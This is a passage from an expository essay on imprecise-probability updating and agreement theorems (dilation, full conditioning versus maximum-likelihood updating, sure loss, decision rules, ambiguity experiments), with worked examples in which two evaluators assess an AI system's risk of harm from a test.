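With finitely many states they must eventually stop, as in the single-prior version. In the formal procedure people announce their whole sets of posterior probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also holds if they announce only the bounds.

The nine-state example from the previous section also works with sets of priors. The hypothesis is that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is 1. Ann learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the state, and Ben learns which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} does. This time they share the set of all priors that make no state more than twice as probable as any other, which is the density ratio class with a factor of 2 around the uniform prior.

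Ann has learned "1, 2 or 3". Her probability for the hypothesis is lowest, at 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1/5, under priors where state 3 is half as probable as each of the other two. It is highest, at 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1/2, under priors where state 3 is twice as probable as each of the others. Ben has learned "1, 2, 3 or 4", and by the same reasoning his range is 2/6 to 4/6.

| Round | Ann announces | Ben announces | States left afterwards |
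| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 1/5 to 1/2 | 1–3 |

The announcements eliminate the same states as they did with a single prior. Ann's second announcement again rules out state 4, and Ben's range drops to between 1/5 and 1/2. The third round rules out nothing, and Ann and Ben stop.

They would have reached the same final range by telling each other their findings, because only states 1 to 3 are consistent with both "1, 2 or 3" and "1, 2, 3 or 4".

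### The theorem and its proof

Let C be the set of states left when the exchange stops. An evaluator's *remaining findings* are the ones that the other evaluator still can't rule out. In the nine-state example, Ann has one, "1, 2 or 3". In the test example she has two, because Ben can't tell whether her result was positive or negative.

*If neither evaluator's remaining findings dilate the hypothesis, then both evaluators have the same lower probability and the same upper probability for it.*

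Dilation here means that every remaining finding gives a wider range that contains the range the shared set gives on C alone.

Proof. The last round ruled out nothing, so Ann would have announced the same range, from l to u, after any of her remaining findings. Averaging each prior's values over these findings, as in the lemma from the previous section, shows that every prior's probability for the hypothesis given C also lies between l and u. Ann's range therefore contains the range of probabilities given C.

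Now either Ann's range equals the range on C or it is wider. If it is wider, it is wider after every remaining finding, which is dilation. So if Ann's remaining findings do not dilate the hypothesis, her range is the range on C. The same goes for Ben, and if neither of them dilates, they have the same range. ∎

The theorem needs the looser sense of dilation, in which one end of the range may stay fixed. The test example shows why if we add a prior that puts the risk at 2% and treats the test as uninformative. Ben, who hasn't seen the test, now reports 2–10%. Ann reports 2–18% after either result, so the exchange stops at once. They have the same lower bound but different upper bounds, and Ann's range has moved at only one end.

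The proof also shows what kinds of difference can last:

| Whose remaining findings dilate the hypothesis | Final ranges |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's | The same |
| Only one evaluator's | Different, with that evaluator's range containing the other's |
| Both evaluators' | The same or different, and neither has to contain the other |

In the second case, the non-dilating evaluator's range is the range on C, and the other evaluator's is wider. The total gap between the two evaluators' bounds is Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman's measure of dilation. For Ann's 2–18% and Ben's 10%, it is 16 percentage points, eight at each end.

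The argument applies to each evaluator separately, so it also holds for a panel of ten who announce publicly. Panel members whose private evidence does not dilate the hypothesis will all end with the same range, and everyone else's range will contain it.

### From equal bounds to equal sets

Two people with the same bounds may still have different values between them. Suppose the shared set contains only four priors, each of which gives a positive test a probability of 50%:

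| Prior | Harm before the test | Harm after a positive | Harm after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | 25% |

Ann sees the test result and Ben doesn't. Her values are 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% whatever the result is, and his are 10%, 20% and 30%. Both ranges run from 10% to 30%, neither has dilated, and he learns nothing from her announcement. But the sets still differ, because 20% is only in his, and 15% and 25% are only in hers.

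Zhang and colleagues rule this out by requiring the set of priors to be closed and connected, as Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva did for partial agreement. Each person's posterior probabilities then fill the interval between their bounds, including the endpoints. Two people with the same bounds must therefore have the same set of values, so they fully agree if there is no dilation. If the set of priors were connected but not closed, one person's values might include an endpoint that the other's only approached.

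Zhang and colleagues show that partial agreement requires less. A closed set is enough, even if it has gaps, as long as neither person's remaining findings dilate the hypothesis. Closure ensures that some prior reaches each bound, and without dilation the two people have the same bounds, so they share at least those values. In the two-prior example, Ann's values were 0 and 1 and Ben's only value was 1/2. Seeing the test had widened Ann's range from exactly 1/2 to bounds of 0 and 1. Without that dilation, the gap in the set could not have left them with no value in common.

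Density ratio classes never dilate, and they are closed and connected. Zhang and colleagues can therefore guarantee that people who share such a class will reach full agreement, whatever their evidence, as long as they continue the exchange until it stops.

In a density ratio class, the odds under the base prior are always the geometric mean of the odds at the two ends of the range. In the nine-state example, Ann's range of 1/5 to 1/2 corresponds to odds between 1/4 and 1. Their geometric mean is 1/2, which is a probability of 1/3, the number Ann announced in the single-prior version. Ben's range of 1/3 to 2/3 likewise gives the 1/2 he announced in that version. Anyone who hears a range can work out the base probability, and vice versa. Exchanging ranges is therefore equivalent to exchanging base probabilities, so the guarantee for single priors applies.

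The corollary doesn't help Ann and Ben with the AI test, since their set of priors is not a density ratio class.

### One evaluator sees the test

In the test example, Ben has no private evidence, so his range is based only on the common information and is exactly 10%. Ann would announce 2–18% after either test result, so Ben can't infer the result from her announcement, and the exchange stops after one round.

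Ben knows that Ann has his priors, follows his rule and has seen more than he has, and he knows that her range is 2–18%. If they shared a single prior, he would adopt her number. But she could have reached that range with either of two opinions, depending on which result she saw, and when Ben averages the two under each prior, he gets 10% again.

If Ann tells him that the result was positive, he updates every prior on it and reaches 2–18% himself, which ends the disagreement.

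Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same kind that uses a contamination model. If we relabel it as a test for a harm, the base prior gives harm and a positive result a probability of 1/2 each and makes them independent. The shared set contains every mixture of 80% base prior and 20% any other distribution. Ben, who has no evidence, has a range of 40–60% for the harm. After a positive result, the base prior contributes 0.2 each to "harm and positive" and "no harm and positive", and the remaining 0.2 can go entirely to either. Ann's range is therefore 0.2/0.6 to 0.4/0.6, or 33–67%. Her range would be the same after a negative result, so both ranges are common knowledge and the difference lasts.

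### When the announcement gives the result away

Dilation doesn't always lead to a lasting difference. Suppose Ann and Ben are fairly confident that the test works, so their priors let d run only from −2 to +8 points. They still put the risk at exactly 10% before the test. Afterwards, Ann's range depends on the result:

| Result | Ann's range |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | 8–18% |
| Negative | 2–12% |

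Both ranges extend both below and above 10%, so the test dilates the risk as before. But when Ann announces 8–18%, Ben can tell that the result was positive, so he updates on it and announces 8–18% in the next round. Ann has only one finding left, and it can't dilate the risk because it is already part of the common information.

Conversely, evidence that does not dilate the risk at first may do so later. Suppose that, before the test, Ann has a 20% chance of finding conclusive proof that the model is harmless. If she doesn't find it, she sees a test result, and everything is as in the original example, with d from −8 to +8. Ben starts at 8%, which is 80% of 10%. Ann's possible findings do not dilate the risk at this point, because one of them would reduce it to zero. When she announces 2–18%, Ben infers that she found no proof and moves up to 10%. He still can't tell whether the test was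 positive, and Ann's two remaining possible findings do dilate the risk, so Ann ends at 2–18% and Ben at 10%.

To tell whether a difference will last, two people have to look at the evidence that is still private when they stop talking. Checking for dilation at the beginning could wrongly suggest that the difference will last, or that it won't.

Ann's announcement is uninformative in the original example only because the limits on d are exactly symmetrical. If d ran from −7.9 to +8, her range would be 2.1–18% after a positive and 2–17.9% after a negative, so Ben could infer the result from her range. A lasting difference therefore looks like a rare exception, much like the single-prior example that depends on exactly fair coins.

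There are two reasons not to dismiss it so quickly. Symmetrical limits are a natural choice for someone who has no idea which way a piece of evidence points, whereas limits of −7.9 and +8 would need some explanation. Rounding also restores the problem. Both ranges are 2–18% to the nearest percentage point, so Ben would need tenths of a point from people who reported ranges because they did not trust precise figures.

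### When both evaluators dilate

As in the earlier contamination example, Ann sees a test result and has a range of 33–67%, but this time Ben has evidence of his own. Somebody reliable tells him whether the result is correct, meaning positive for a harmful model or negative for a harmless one, but he doesn't see the result itself. Zhang and colleagues use this pair of partitions to illustrate Aumann's theorem for a single prior.

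Under the base prior, Ben's information is as uninformative about the harm as Ann's, because a test that is right half the time is equally likely to be right about a harmful model and a harmless one. With the contamination added, learning that the result is correct widens his range from 40–60% to 33–67%, and learning that it is wrong would do the same. Ann's range has dilated by the same amount, so both evaluators announce 33–67%. The set of priors is closed and connected, so they fully agree and the exchange stops.

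Yet Ann knows that the test was positive, and Ben knows that it was correct. If either had told the other what they knew, the other would have known for certain that the harm will occur.

A difference can also last when Ann's and Ben's credences both dilate. Suppose they both put a risk at exactly 10%, and each runs a different test with three equally likely results. Under every prior, one of Ann's results would mean a risk of 18% and the other two would mean 6%, but the priors differ on which result means 18%. One of Ben's results would mean 2% and the other two would mean 14%, and the priors again differ on which result means 2%. Each test's results average to the original 10%, since (18 + 6 + 6)/3 and (2 + 14 + 14)/3 both equal 10.

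Ann reports 6–18% and Ben reports 2–14% whatever their tests show, so neither can infer the other's result from the reported range. Their priors are identical, and they would have reported each other's ranges if they had swapped tests. But neither range contains the other, unlike 2–18% and 10%, so to an outsider one evaluator simply looks more worried than the other.

Ann and Ben could end the dispute by showing each other their results. If the two tests are independent given whether the harm will occur, and the priors include every combination of Ann's alarming result and Ben's reassuring one, their shared range becomes roughly 1–24%, which is wider than the range either of them had before.

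### Why people should exchange evidence

If Ann and Ben exchange only their ranges, they can remain in disagreement when one sentence about the test would have resolved it, or agree on a range when their combined evidence would have given them certainty. Neither can happen if they exchange the evidence itself, because people with the same priors and the same total evidence always end with the same set. At best, exchanging ranges leads to the same result less directly, as in the nine-state example.

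Inferring what someone found from the credence they announce is also hard. The LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* notes that ideal Bayesians are superintelligent, and that a person imitating them who hears that someone's credence is now 70% will probably have no idea what follows from it. The reviewer concludes that sharing observations and analysis is the key to agreement in practice. Ranges make the calculation even harder. For each finding Ann might have made, Ben has to work out the lowest and highest probability that any prior in the set would give, and compare both with the bounds she announced. If they still disagree, he also has to consider whether one of them made a mistake.

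A range is still useful to Ben if he can't see the evidence. In the example with d from −2 to +8, Ann's report of 8–18% is as informative to him as the test result. But he can know this only if he knows what she would have reported after a negative result.

### Evaluators who ignore dilating evidence

Zhang and colleagues restate their theorem for people they call dilation-averse. Such an evaluator checks whether her possible findings dilate the hypothesis. If they do, she sets her finding aside and reports the range that the set gives on the common information. Otherwise she uses full conditioning.

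If two people share a set of priors, and it is common knowledge that both are dilation-averse, they can't have common knowledge that their bounds differ. If the set of priors is also closed and connected, they can't have common knowledge that their sets of posterior probabilities differ at all.

When both ranges are common knowledge, everyone reports the same range. By the earlier argument, an evaluator whose findings don't dilate the hypothesis has the range based on the common information. An evaluator whose findings do dilate it reports that range by policy.

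In the test example, Ann looks at the positive result, sees that either result would have widened her range, and stays at 10% with Ben. An earlier section covers whether she can justify ignoring the result, but her policy also affects Ben. Suppose, as before, that d runs from −2 to +8. If Ann uses full conditioning, she announces 8–18%, and Ben infers that the test was positive and moves to 8–18% too. If she is dilation-averse, she announces 10% whatever she has seen, so Ben learns nothing. They then agree on 10%, although Ann has seen evidence that would have moved them both.

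The policy is no better when Ann and Ben each have half of the information needed to find the answer. In the contamination example, if they avoided dilation, both would stay at 40–60% instead of moving to 33–67%, and they still would not discover that the harm is certain. Their range would be narrower than full conditioning would give them, but they would have no more reason to trust it.

The agreement also depends on Ann and Ben each knowing that the other follows the policy. If Ben thinks Ann uses full conditioning and hears her report exactly 10%, he will conclude that she hasn't seen the test and may run it again.

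### Overlapping priors and other updating rules

Zhang and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is what happens when evaluators' sets of priors only partly overlap. The theorem cannot apply unchanged, because such evaluators' bounds can differ without any dilation. This happened in the previous section's example, where Ann's priors put a risk at 1–10%, Ben's put it at 10–40%, and neither had private evidence.

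The proof still works up to its last step. If Ann's remaining findings don't dilate the hypothesis for her set of priors, her final range is the one her set gives on the common information C, and the same holds for Ben and his set. Without dilation, then, any difference between their final ranges comes from a difference in what their priors imply given C. The last step fails because there are now two ranges on C, one for each set, instead of one.

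Dilation can even hide such a difference. Suppose Ann has the priors of the original test example, which all put the risk at 10%. Ben's priors put it anywhere from 2% to 18%, and they all treat the test as uninformative. The two sets share one prior, which has a risk of 10% and d at 0. Before the test, Ann reports 10% and Ben reports 2–18%. After Ann has seen the result, both report 2–18%. Somebody who knew only the ranges would think the test had resolved a disagreement, but Ben's range has not changed and Ann has only become less certain. When priors merely overlap, dilation in one evaluator's range no longer guarantees that the two ranges differ.

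The other open question concerns evaluators who don't use full conditioning. Zhang and colleagues mention the Dempster–Shafer rule, which Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva treat as another name for maximum-likelihood updating, in which an evaluator keeps only the priors that gave her evidence the highest probability. The proof relies on averaging each prior's values over all the remaining findings. Under maximum-likelihood updating, a prior kept after one finding may be dropped after another, so Ann's range after a positive and her range after a negative can come from different priors. The average of a single prior's values then doesn't constrain the range she reports.

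## Same priors and evidence, different rules

So far Ann and Ben have followed the same rule, and their ranges differed because one had seen evidence the other had not. Now suppose they have the same set of priors and have both seen the test result, but Ann uses full conditioning while Ben uses maximum-likelihood updating. Ben discards every prior except those that gave the observed result the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

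### A test with an unknown false-positive rate

Ann and Ben both think a system has a 10% chance of being harmful, and they know that a test detects 90% of harmful systems. They don't know how often it flags harmless ones. Their priors put this false-positive rate, f, anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Under each prior, the probability of a positive is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f. Three of the priors show the pattern:

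| False-positive rate | Probability of a positive | Harm after a positive | Probability of a negative | Harm after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 1/2 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 36% | 1/4 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 54% | 1/6 | 46% | 2.2% |

After a positive result, Ann's range is 1/6 to 1/2. Ben keeps only the prior with f at 50%, because it gave a positive the highest probability, and says exactly 1/6. After a negative result, Ann's range is about 1.2–2.2%. Ben keeps only the prior with f at 10%, for the same reason, and says about 1.2%.

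Ben ends up at the bottom of Ann's range both times. All the priors assign a 9% probability to a system being harmful and testing positive, and 1% to its being harmful and testing negative. A prior that makes either result more probable must therefore assign more probability to harmless systems producing it, which lowers the risk given that result.

If the detection rate were the unknown instead, Ben would end up at the top of Ann's range. For example, if f is known to be 10% and the detection rate could be anything from 50% to 90%, Ann's range after a positive is 36–50% and Ben says 50%. After a negative, her range is 1.2–5.8% and he says 5.8%. So whether maximum-likelihood updating is cautious or relaxed depends on which rate is unknown.

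Ben's rule doesn't prevent dilation either. In the test example, every prior assigns a 50% probability to a positive result, so Ben has no reason to discard any of them, and his credence widens from 10% to 2–18%, as Ann's does.

### Should a result count against a prior?

The formal case for Ben's rule goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991). They saw the rule as a possible foundation for classical statistics, where researchers often choose the hypothesis under which their data were most probable.

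This argument has some merit. A positive result is evidence about the test as well as the system, since it was three times as probable with f at 50% as with f at 10%. Ann ignores that comparison. She updates each prior, but one that predicted the result badly still counts for as much as one that predicted it well. According to *Updating under Imprecise Information* (2024), full conditioning lets people have a subjective view about the state of the world but not about the source of their information, whereas maximum-likelihood updating uses the signal to judge both. The paper also says the rationale for adopting either rule is not entirely clear.

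But Ben takes the comparison much too far. Someone with a single prior spread evenly over values of f from 10% to 50% expects a false-positive rate of 30% before the test. One positive raises that to 33%, and she puts the risk at 25%. Ben treats the same positive as if it had established that f is 50%, and he would have treated a negative as if it had established that f is 10%.

His two answers are inconsistent. If f is 50%, his later estimates will average 9.6%, and if f is 10%, they will average 4%. So although he is sure today that the risk is 10%, under every one of his priors he can expect his later estimates to average less than that.

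The order of the evidence can also matter. Suppose the test runs twice on the same system, the results are independent given whether the system is harmful, and one is positive and the other negative. An evaluator who sees the positive first keeps only the prior with f at 50%, and after the negative she puts the risk at 3.8%. An evaluator who sees the negative first keeps only the prior with f at 10%, and after the positive she is back at 10%. They disagree even though they started with the same priors, have the same total evidence and both use maximum-likelihood updating. Full conditioning gives 3.8–10% in either order. Ben can avoid this order dependence by returning to his original set of priors each time and updating on all the evidence at once, but then he has to keep every prior.

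Small differences in probability can also have large effects. Suppose that in the test example the prior with d at +8 gave a positive result a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%, while the other priors stayed the same. Ben would keep only that prior and report about 18% after a positive result, instead of 2–18%.

### Discarding only the poorly supported priors

A natural compromise is to keep every prior that gave the result at least some fraction of the highest probability. Call the fraction α. With α at 1 this is Ben's rule, and with α close to 0 it is Ann's. For the test with the unknown false-positive rate, it gives:

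| α | Harm after a positive | Harm after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 16.7–20.8% | 1.2–1.5% |
| 0.5 | 16.7–33.3% | 1.2–2.2% |
| 1/3 or less | 16.7–50% | 1.2–2.2% |

Economists have proposed several such rules. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) describes a family of rules that includes full conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases. In *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, the decision maker forms posteriors only from priors that pass a plausibility test based on the data.

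With α at 0.5, a weakly informative result eliminates few priors or none, which seems right. After a negative result, the evaluator keeps them all, because even the worst of them assigned that result a probability of 46%, more than half the maximum of 82%. But she has to choose α, and the evidence doesn't determine its value. Two evaluators who agree that poorly supported priors should be eliminated can still end with different upper bounds because one chose 0.5 and the other 0.8.

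### Contraction and sure loss

Dilation is one of three "unsettling" kinds of update that Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare across rules. The others are:

- *Contraction*, in which every possible finding would give a range strictly inside the old one.
- *Sure loss*, in which every possible finding would move the whole range above the old one, or every possible finding would move it below.

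Full conditioning can't produce either of these, because each prior's present probability is the average of its later ones. But it can give wider ranges. Gong and Meng prove that, for the class of sets they study, the range from full conditioning always contains the range from Dempster's rule, which for those sets is the same as maximum-likelihood updating.

Their example of sure loss is an old puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is the one with parole, the guard had to name B. If A has parole, the guard could have named either, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. Then

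P(A lives | guard names B) = δ / (1 + δ).

Since δ could be anything from 0 to 1, full conditioning takes A's chance from exactly 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2 when the guard names B. The range would be the same if the guard named C, so this is dilation. Under maximum-likelihood updating, A keeps only the prior with δ at 1, which made "B" most probable, and his chance rises to 1/2. If the guard names C, A keeps only the prior with δ at 0, and his chance also rises to 1/2.

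A bookmaker could profit from this. Before the guard speaks, A thinks a ticket that pays 1 if he lives is worth 1/3, so he should be willing to sell it for 0.35. Afterwards he should be willing to buy it back for 0.49. He then loses 0.14, which anyone could have predicted before the guard spoke.

Ben's estimates for the false-positive example don't meet the definition of sure loss, because 16.7% is above the original 10% and 1.2% is below it. But a bookmaker can make him lose money whatever the result by adding one more bet. Before the test, Ben buys for 100 a ticket that pays 1,000 if the system is harmful. He also pays 69 for a ticket that pays 150 if the test is negative, which is a fair price or better because the probability of a negative is at least 46% under all his priors. After the test, he sells the first ticket at his new price, which is about 167 after a positive and 12 after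 a negative. He loses about 2 if the test is positive and about 7 if it is negative. Ann would not sell her ticket for 167 after a positive, because it would be worth 500 under some of her priors.

An example from Andrew Gelman illustrates contraction. A boxer is to fight a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports that they matched, meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Unlike in the earlier puzzle about a coin and an unknown proposition, the priors here allow any connection between the two events. Under maximum-likelihood updating, only the priors on which the coin and the fight were certain to match survive, and they all give the boxer exactly 1/2. A report of a mismatch would leave only the priors on which a mismatch was certain, and they also give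 the boxer 1/2. So the range for the boxer narrows from 0–1 to a single point whatever the witness says. If that were justified, the evaluator could have said 1/2 without waiting for the witness.

Gong and Meng accept that the narrower answer can be right. If the witness meant that the coin decided the fight, the boxer's chance was 1/2. If the witness just happened to see both events, an evaluator has no reason to assume such a link, and the full-conditioning range of 0–1 makes more sense. They think an evaluator has to settle what the witness could have reported, and why, before choosing a rule. The same applies to a test result that comes with no account of how the test was run or which results people would have passed on.

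Their invented election poll shows more clearly what each rule does with missing information. Out of 100 voters, 40 state both a candidate and a party, 20 state only a candidate, 20 only a party and 20 neither. The responses are symmetrical between the two candidates and between the two parties, so Clinton's overall support is between 30% and 70%. The question is how much support she has among Democrats.

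| Rule | How it treats voters of unknown party | Clinton's support among Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full conditioning | Tries every way of assigning them | 17–83% |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | Counts them all as Democrats | 29–71% |
| Geometric rule | Leaves them out | 33–67% |

The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, divides the lowest probability of "hypothesis and finding" by the lowest probability of the finding. The ranges among Republicans are the same, so an evaluator who uses the geometric rule will be surer of a voter's choice after learning the party, whichever it is, while one who uses either of the other rules will be less sure. Gong and Meng prove that, for their class of sets and for findings with two possible values, a finding that dilates a hypothesis under Dempster's rule contracts it under the geometric rule, and vice versa.

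How much sure loss and dilation matter depends on what the range is for. If the bounds are prices at which someone will bet, sure loss is intolerable, while dilation only makes the bettor turn down more bets. If the range estimates some true value, Gong and Meng find dilation more troubling and sure loss less so. For evaluators whose ranges will guide a decision, the betting interpretation seems closer, which favours full conditioning.

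### Maximum-likelihood updaters who can't agree

If Ann and Ben both used maximum-likelihood updating on the same priors and the same pooled evidence, they would get the same answer. If they see different evidence and exchange only their conclusions, they are not guaranteed even partial agreement, as Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva show with three examples.

In one, Ann and Ben have the same priors. A system comes from one of three developers, X, Y and Z, in unknown proportions. Two thirds of each developer's systems are harmful, so the risk is 2/3 under every prior. Each system carries a coloured label:

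| Developer | Label on harmful systems | Label on harmless systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Green | Red |
| Y | Red | Blue |
| Z | Blue | Green |

Ann learns only whether the system came from X, and her probability of harm is 2/3 either way. Ben sees only the label. If it is green, the system is either a harmful one from X or a harmless one from Z. Green labels are most common if all systems come from X, so Ben keeps only that prior and concludes that the system is certainly harmful. He assumes that all systems come from Y if the label is red, or from Z if it is blue, and is again certain of harm. It is therefore common knowledge that Ann's probability is 2/3 and Ben's is 1. Under full conditioning, Ben's range would have been 0–1, which contains Ann's 2/3. His way of updating also exposes him to a sure loss, since any label would have raised his probability from 2/3 to 1.

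If the system came from X and is harmful, Ann and Ben have kept the same prior, on which everything comes from X. They still disagree because Ben would have kept a different prior if he had seen a different label.

In another example, Ann and Ben have the same evidence about a project that may or may not go ahead, but their sets of priors only overlap. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva give some outcomes probability zero, but note that small positive probabilities would also work, and the numbers here use 1% instead. In both sets, the project's chance of going ahead ranges from 4% to 98%. As that chance increases, the risk if the project goes ahead rises from 50% to 98% in Ann's set and falls from 50% to 2% in Ben's. They share one prior, which gives the project a 4% chance of going ahead and a 50% risk if it does.

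When the project goes ahead, full conditioning gives Ann a range of 50–98% and Ben a range of 2–50%, which overlap at 50%. Under maximum-likelihood updating, each keeps only the prior that gave the project the highest probability of going ahead, which leaves Ann at 98% and Ben at 2%. Both discard the prior they shared because it gave the project a low probability of going ahead.

The remaining example varies the two-prior case from the discussion of the agreement theorems. On half of the shared priors a test is almost always right, and on the other half it is almost always wrong. The two halves meet at a prior on which the project will probably be cancelled and the test is uninformative, so the set has no gap. When the project goes ahead, maximum-likelihood updating discards the priors that joined the halves. Ann, who has seen the test result, then has the values 2% and 98%, while Ben, who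 hasn't, has 50%.

Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva restore partial agreement by requiring that the sets of priors be closed and convex, that it be common knowledge which priors each person has kept, and that the two people have kept at least one prior in common. Each example violates one condition. In the first, Ben's choice of prior depends on the label; in the second, Ann and Ben keep different priors; and in the third, the set isn't convex. When the conditions hold, each person would have kept the same priors after any finding that the other can't rule out, so the averaging argument works again. The test example meets the conditions because maximum-likelihood updaters keep all the priors there, so Ann's 2–18% and Ben's 10% still partially agree.

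Requiring everyone to know which priors the others have kept is demanding, and someone who knows that much about a colleague's reasoning could probably have asked to see the evidence.

### From a range to a decision

Return to the test with the unknown false-positive rate. Suppose it has come back positive, and a system may be released only if its risk is below 20%. That limit makes sense if releasing a harmless system gains 1, releasing a harmful one loses 4, and holding a system back is worth 0. The expected value of release is then

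1 − 5 × P(harm),

which is zero at a risk of 20%. Over Ann's range of 1/6 to 1/2, it runs from about +0.17 to −1.5. Whether she should release the system depends on her decision rule.

If she judges each option by its worst case, she compares −1.5 with 0 and holds the system back. If she judges by the best case, she compares 0.17 with 0 and releases it. A mixed rule, which economists call the Hurwicz criterion, gives some weight to each end of the range. Under this rule, she releases the system only if she gives the worst case a weight of 10% or less.

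Levi's rule, also called E-admissibility, permits her to do either, because release is best under the priors that put the risk below 20% and holding back is best under the rest. Two evaluators who follow Levi's rule can therefore make opposite decisions from the same priors, evidence and range without either making a mistake.

The table combines these rules with three ways of updating. The intermediate column uses α at 0.5:

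| Decision rule | Full conditioning (16.7–50%) | Intermediate (16.7–33.3%) | Maximum likelihood (16.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | Hold back | Hold back | Release |
| Equal weights | Hold back | Hold back | Release |
| Best case | Release | Release | Release |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Release |

Ben could be the most cautious of the evaluators and still release the system, because he has discarded every prior that makes the system look dangerous.

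Ann and Ben can find out what they disagree about by asking what each would do given the other's range. If Ann would release a system with a risk of exactly 1/6, and Ben would hold one back at 1/6 to 1/2, they are equally cautious and disagree only about the risk. More evidence about the test would help them, because every updating rule would give the same number if they knew f. If both report 1/6 to 1/2 and still disagree about whether to release the system, measuring f may not change either person's attitude to a wide range, although it could narrow the range enough that they agree on what to do.

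Ann and Ben can disagree even because of how they count costs. Suppose Ben also adopts full conditioning, both judge by the best case, and Ben counts the lost benefit of holding back a harmless system as a cost of 1, instead of counting its release as a gain of 1. This subtracts 1 from the value of both options if the system is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, so each prior, taken alone, ranks the options as before and the limit is still 20%. But for Ben, the best case for release is now a cost of 0.67, at a risk of 1/6, and the best case for holding back is a cost of 0.5, at a risk of 1/2. Ben therefore holds the system back, while Ann releases it. Levi's rule is unaffected by this change because it compares the options under one prior at a time.

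Levi's rule can also exclude a compromise that the worst-case rule would choose. In Ben's way of counting, suppose a restricted release has a loss of 0.82 whether or not the system is harmful. The worst-case loss is 2 for full release and 0.83 for holding back, so a worst-case evaluator chooses the restricted release. But under every prior, either full release or holding back has an expected loss of 0.8 or less, so the restricted release is never the best option and Levi's rule forbids it. Some people will think this counts in the rule's favour, and others will think someone with a wide range of priors should want a safe compromise.

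### How people respond to ambiguous evidence

Economists call uncertainty with unknown probabilities *ambiguity*, and people who prefer bets with known odds *ambiguity-averse*. Experiments on how such people update show whether real evaluators are likely to share an updating rule, but they can't show which rule is rational.

*An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 2000) compared the two main rules using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The subjects were 106 economics undergraduates, 44 of whom answered in individual interviews and 62 in writing. The prize of 1,000 francs was hypothetical. The students first chose between betting on red and betting on blue, and then between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". About two thirds chose red and then "blue or yellow", the usual ambiguity-averse pattern.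 The students then learned that the ball was not yellow and chose between red and blue again.

The rules make opposite predictions for these students. Suppose the number of blue balls could be anything from 0 to 60. Once yellow is excluded, full conditioning gives red a range of 1/3 to 1 and blue a range of 0 to 2/3, so someone who judges by the worst case still prefers red. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she keeps only the prior with 60 blue balls, the one that made "not yellow" most probable. Blue then has a probability of 2/3, so she switches to blue.

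Of the 76 students whose earlier answers called for a set of priors, 42 (55%) made the choices that full conditioning predicts, 22 (29%) made those that maximum-likelihood updating predicts, and 12 fitted neither rule. Cohen and colleagues suggest that each rule may suit a different kind of learning, and that their question may have been closer to the kind that suits full conditioning.

The result supports full conditioning less strongly than it appears to. All 42 students who fitted full conditioning had already preferred red before hearing the news, so anyone who ignored the news and repeated their first answer would have been counted among them. Of the 22 who fitted maximum-likelihood updating, 17 had switched from red to blue, which is harder to explain by students ignoring the news. Three of the other five had preferred blue from the start, and two had been indifferent.

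Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested dilation directly with real money. Ninety-one Princeton undergraduates took part, and the analysis covers 89 of them. Each subject could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. Before valuing the bet, the subject saw a message stating the ball's colour. A chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true.

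This has the same structure as the test example. The chance of winning starts at exactly 1/2, and the message could be evidence for either outcome. If the share of true messages could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the chance of winning dilates to that same range after either message. Full conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating give the same result here, because every prior gives each message a probability of 1/2. Under either rule, an ambiguity-averse person who judges by the worst case should value the bet less after the message, and someone who likes ambiguity should value it more.

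Shishkin and Ortoleva compared what each subject thought the bet was worth with and without a message:

| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Lower value after the message | Same value | Higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects did not react. Only 37% of the ambiguity-averse subjects would give up money to avoid the message, although the theory predicts that all of them would. Those who were more averse to ambiguity were no more likely to change their valuation. The ambiguity-seeking subjects behaved more as the theory predicts, but there were only 17 of them, and Shishkin and Ortoleva warn that errors in one answer could have exaggerated that result.

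They suggest that subjects may use some other updating rule, or may choose to ignore messages that can only hurt them. The results also fit a rule by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, under which people make the best plan they can before the message arrives and then carry it out. An ambiguity-averse person who plans in advance does best by acting as if she had not seen the message, as with the decision to release a model in the test example. But the experiment measured what people would pay for a bet, not what they believed. A subject who thought her chance of winning was now somewhere between 20% and 80%, and stuck to her plan, would have given the same answers as one whose credence never moved from 1/2.

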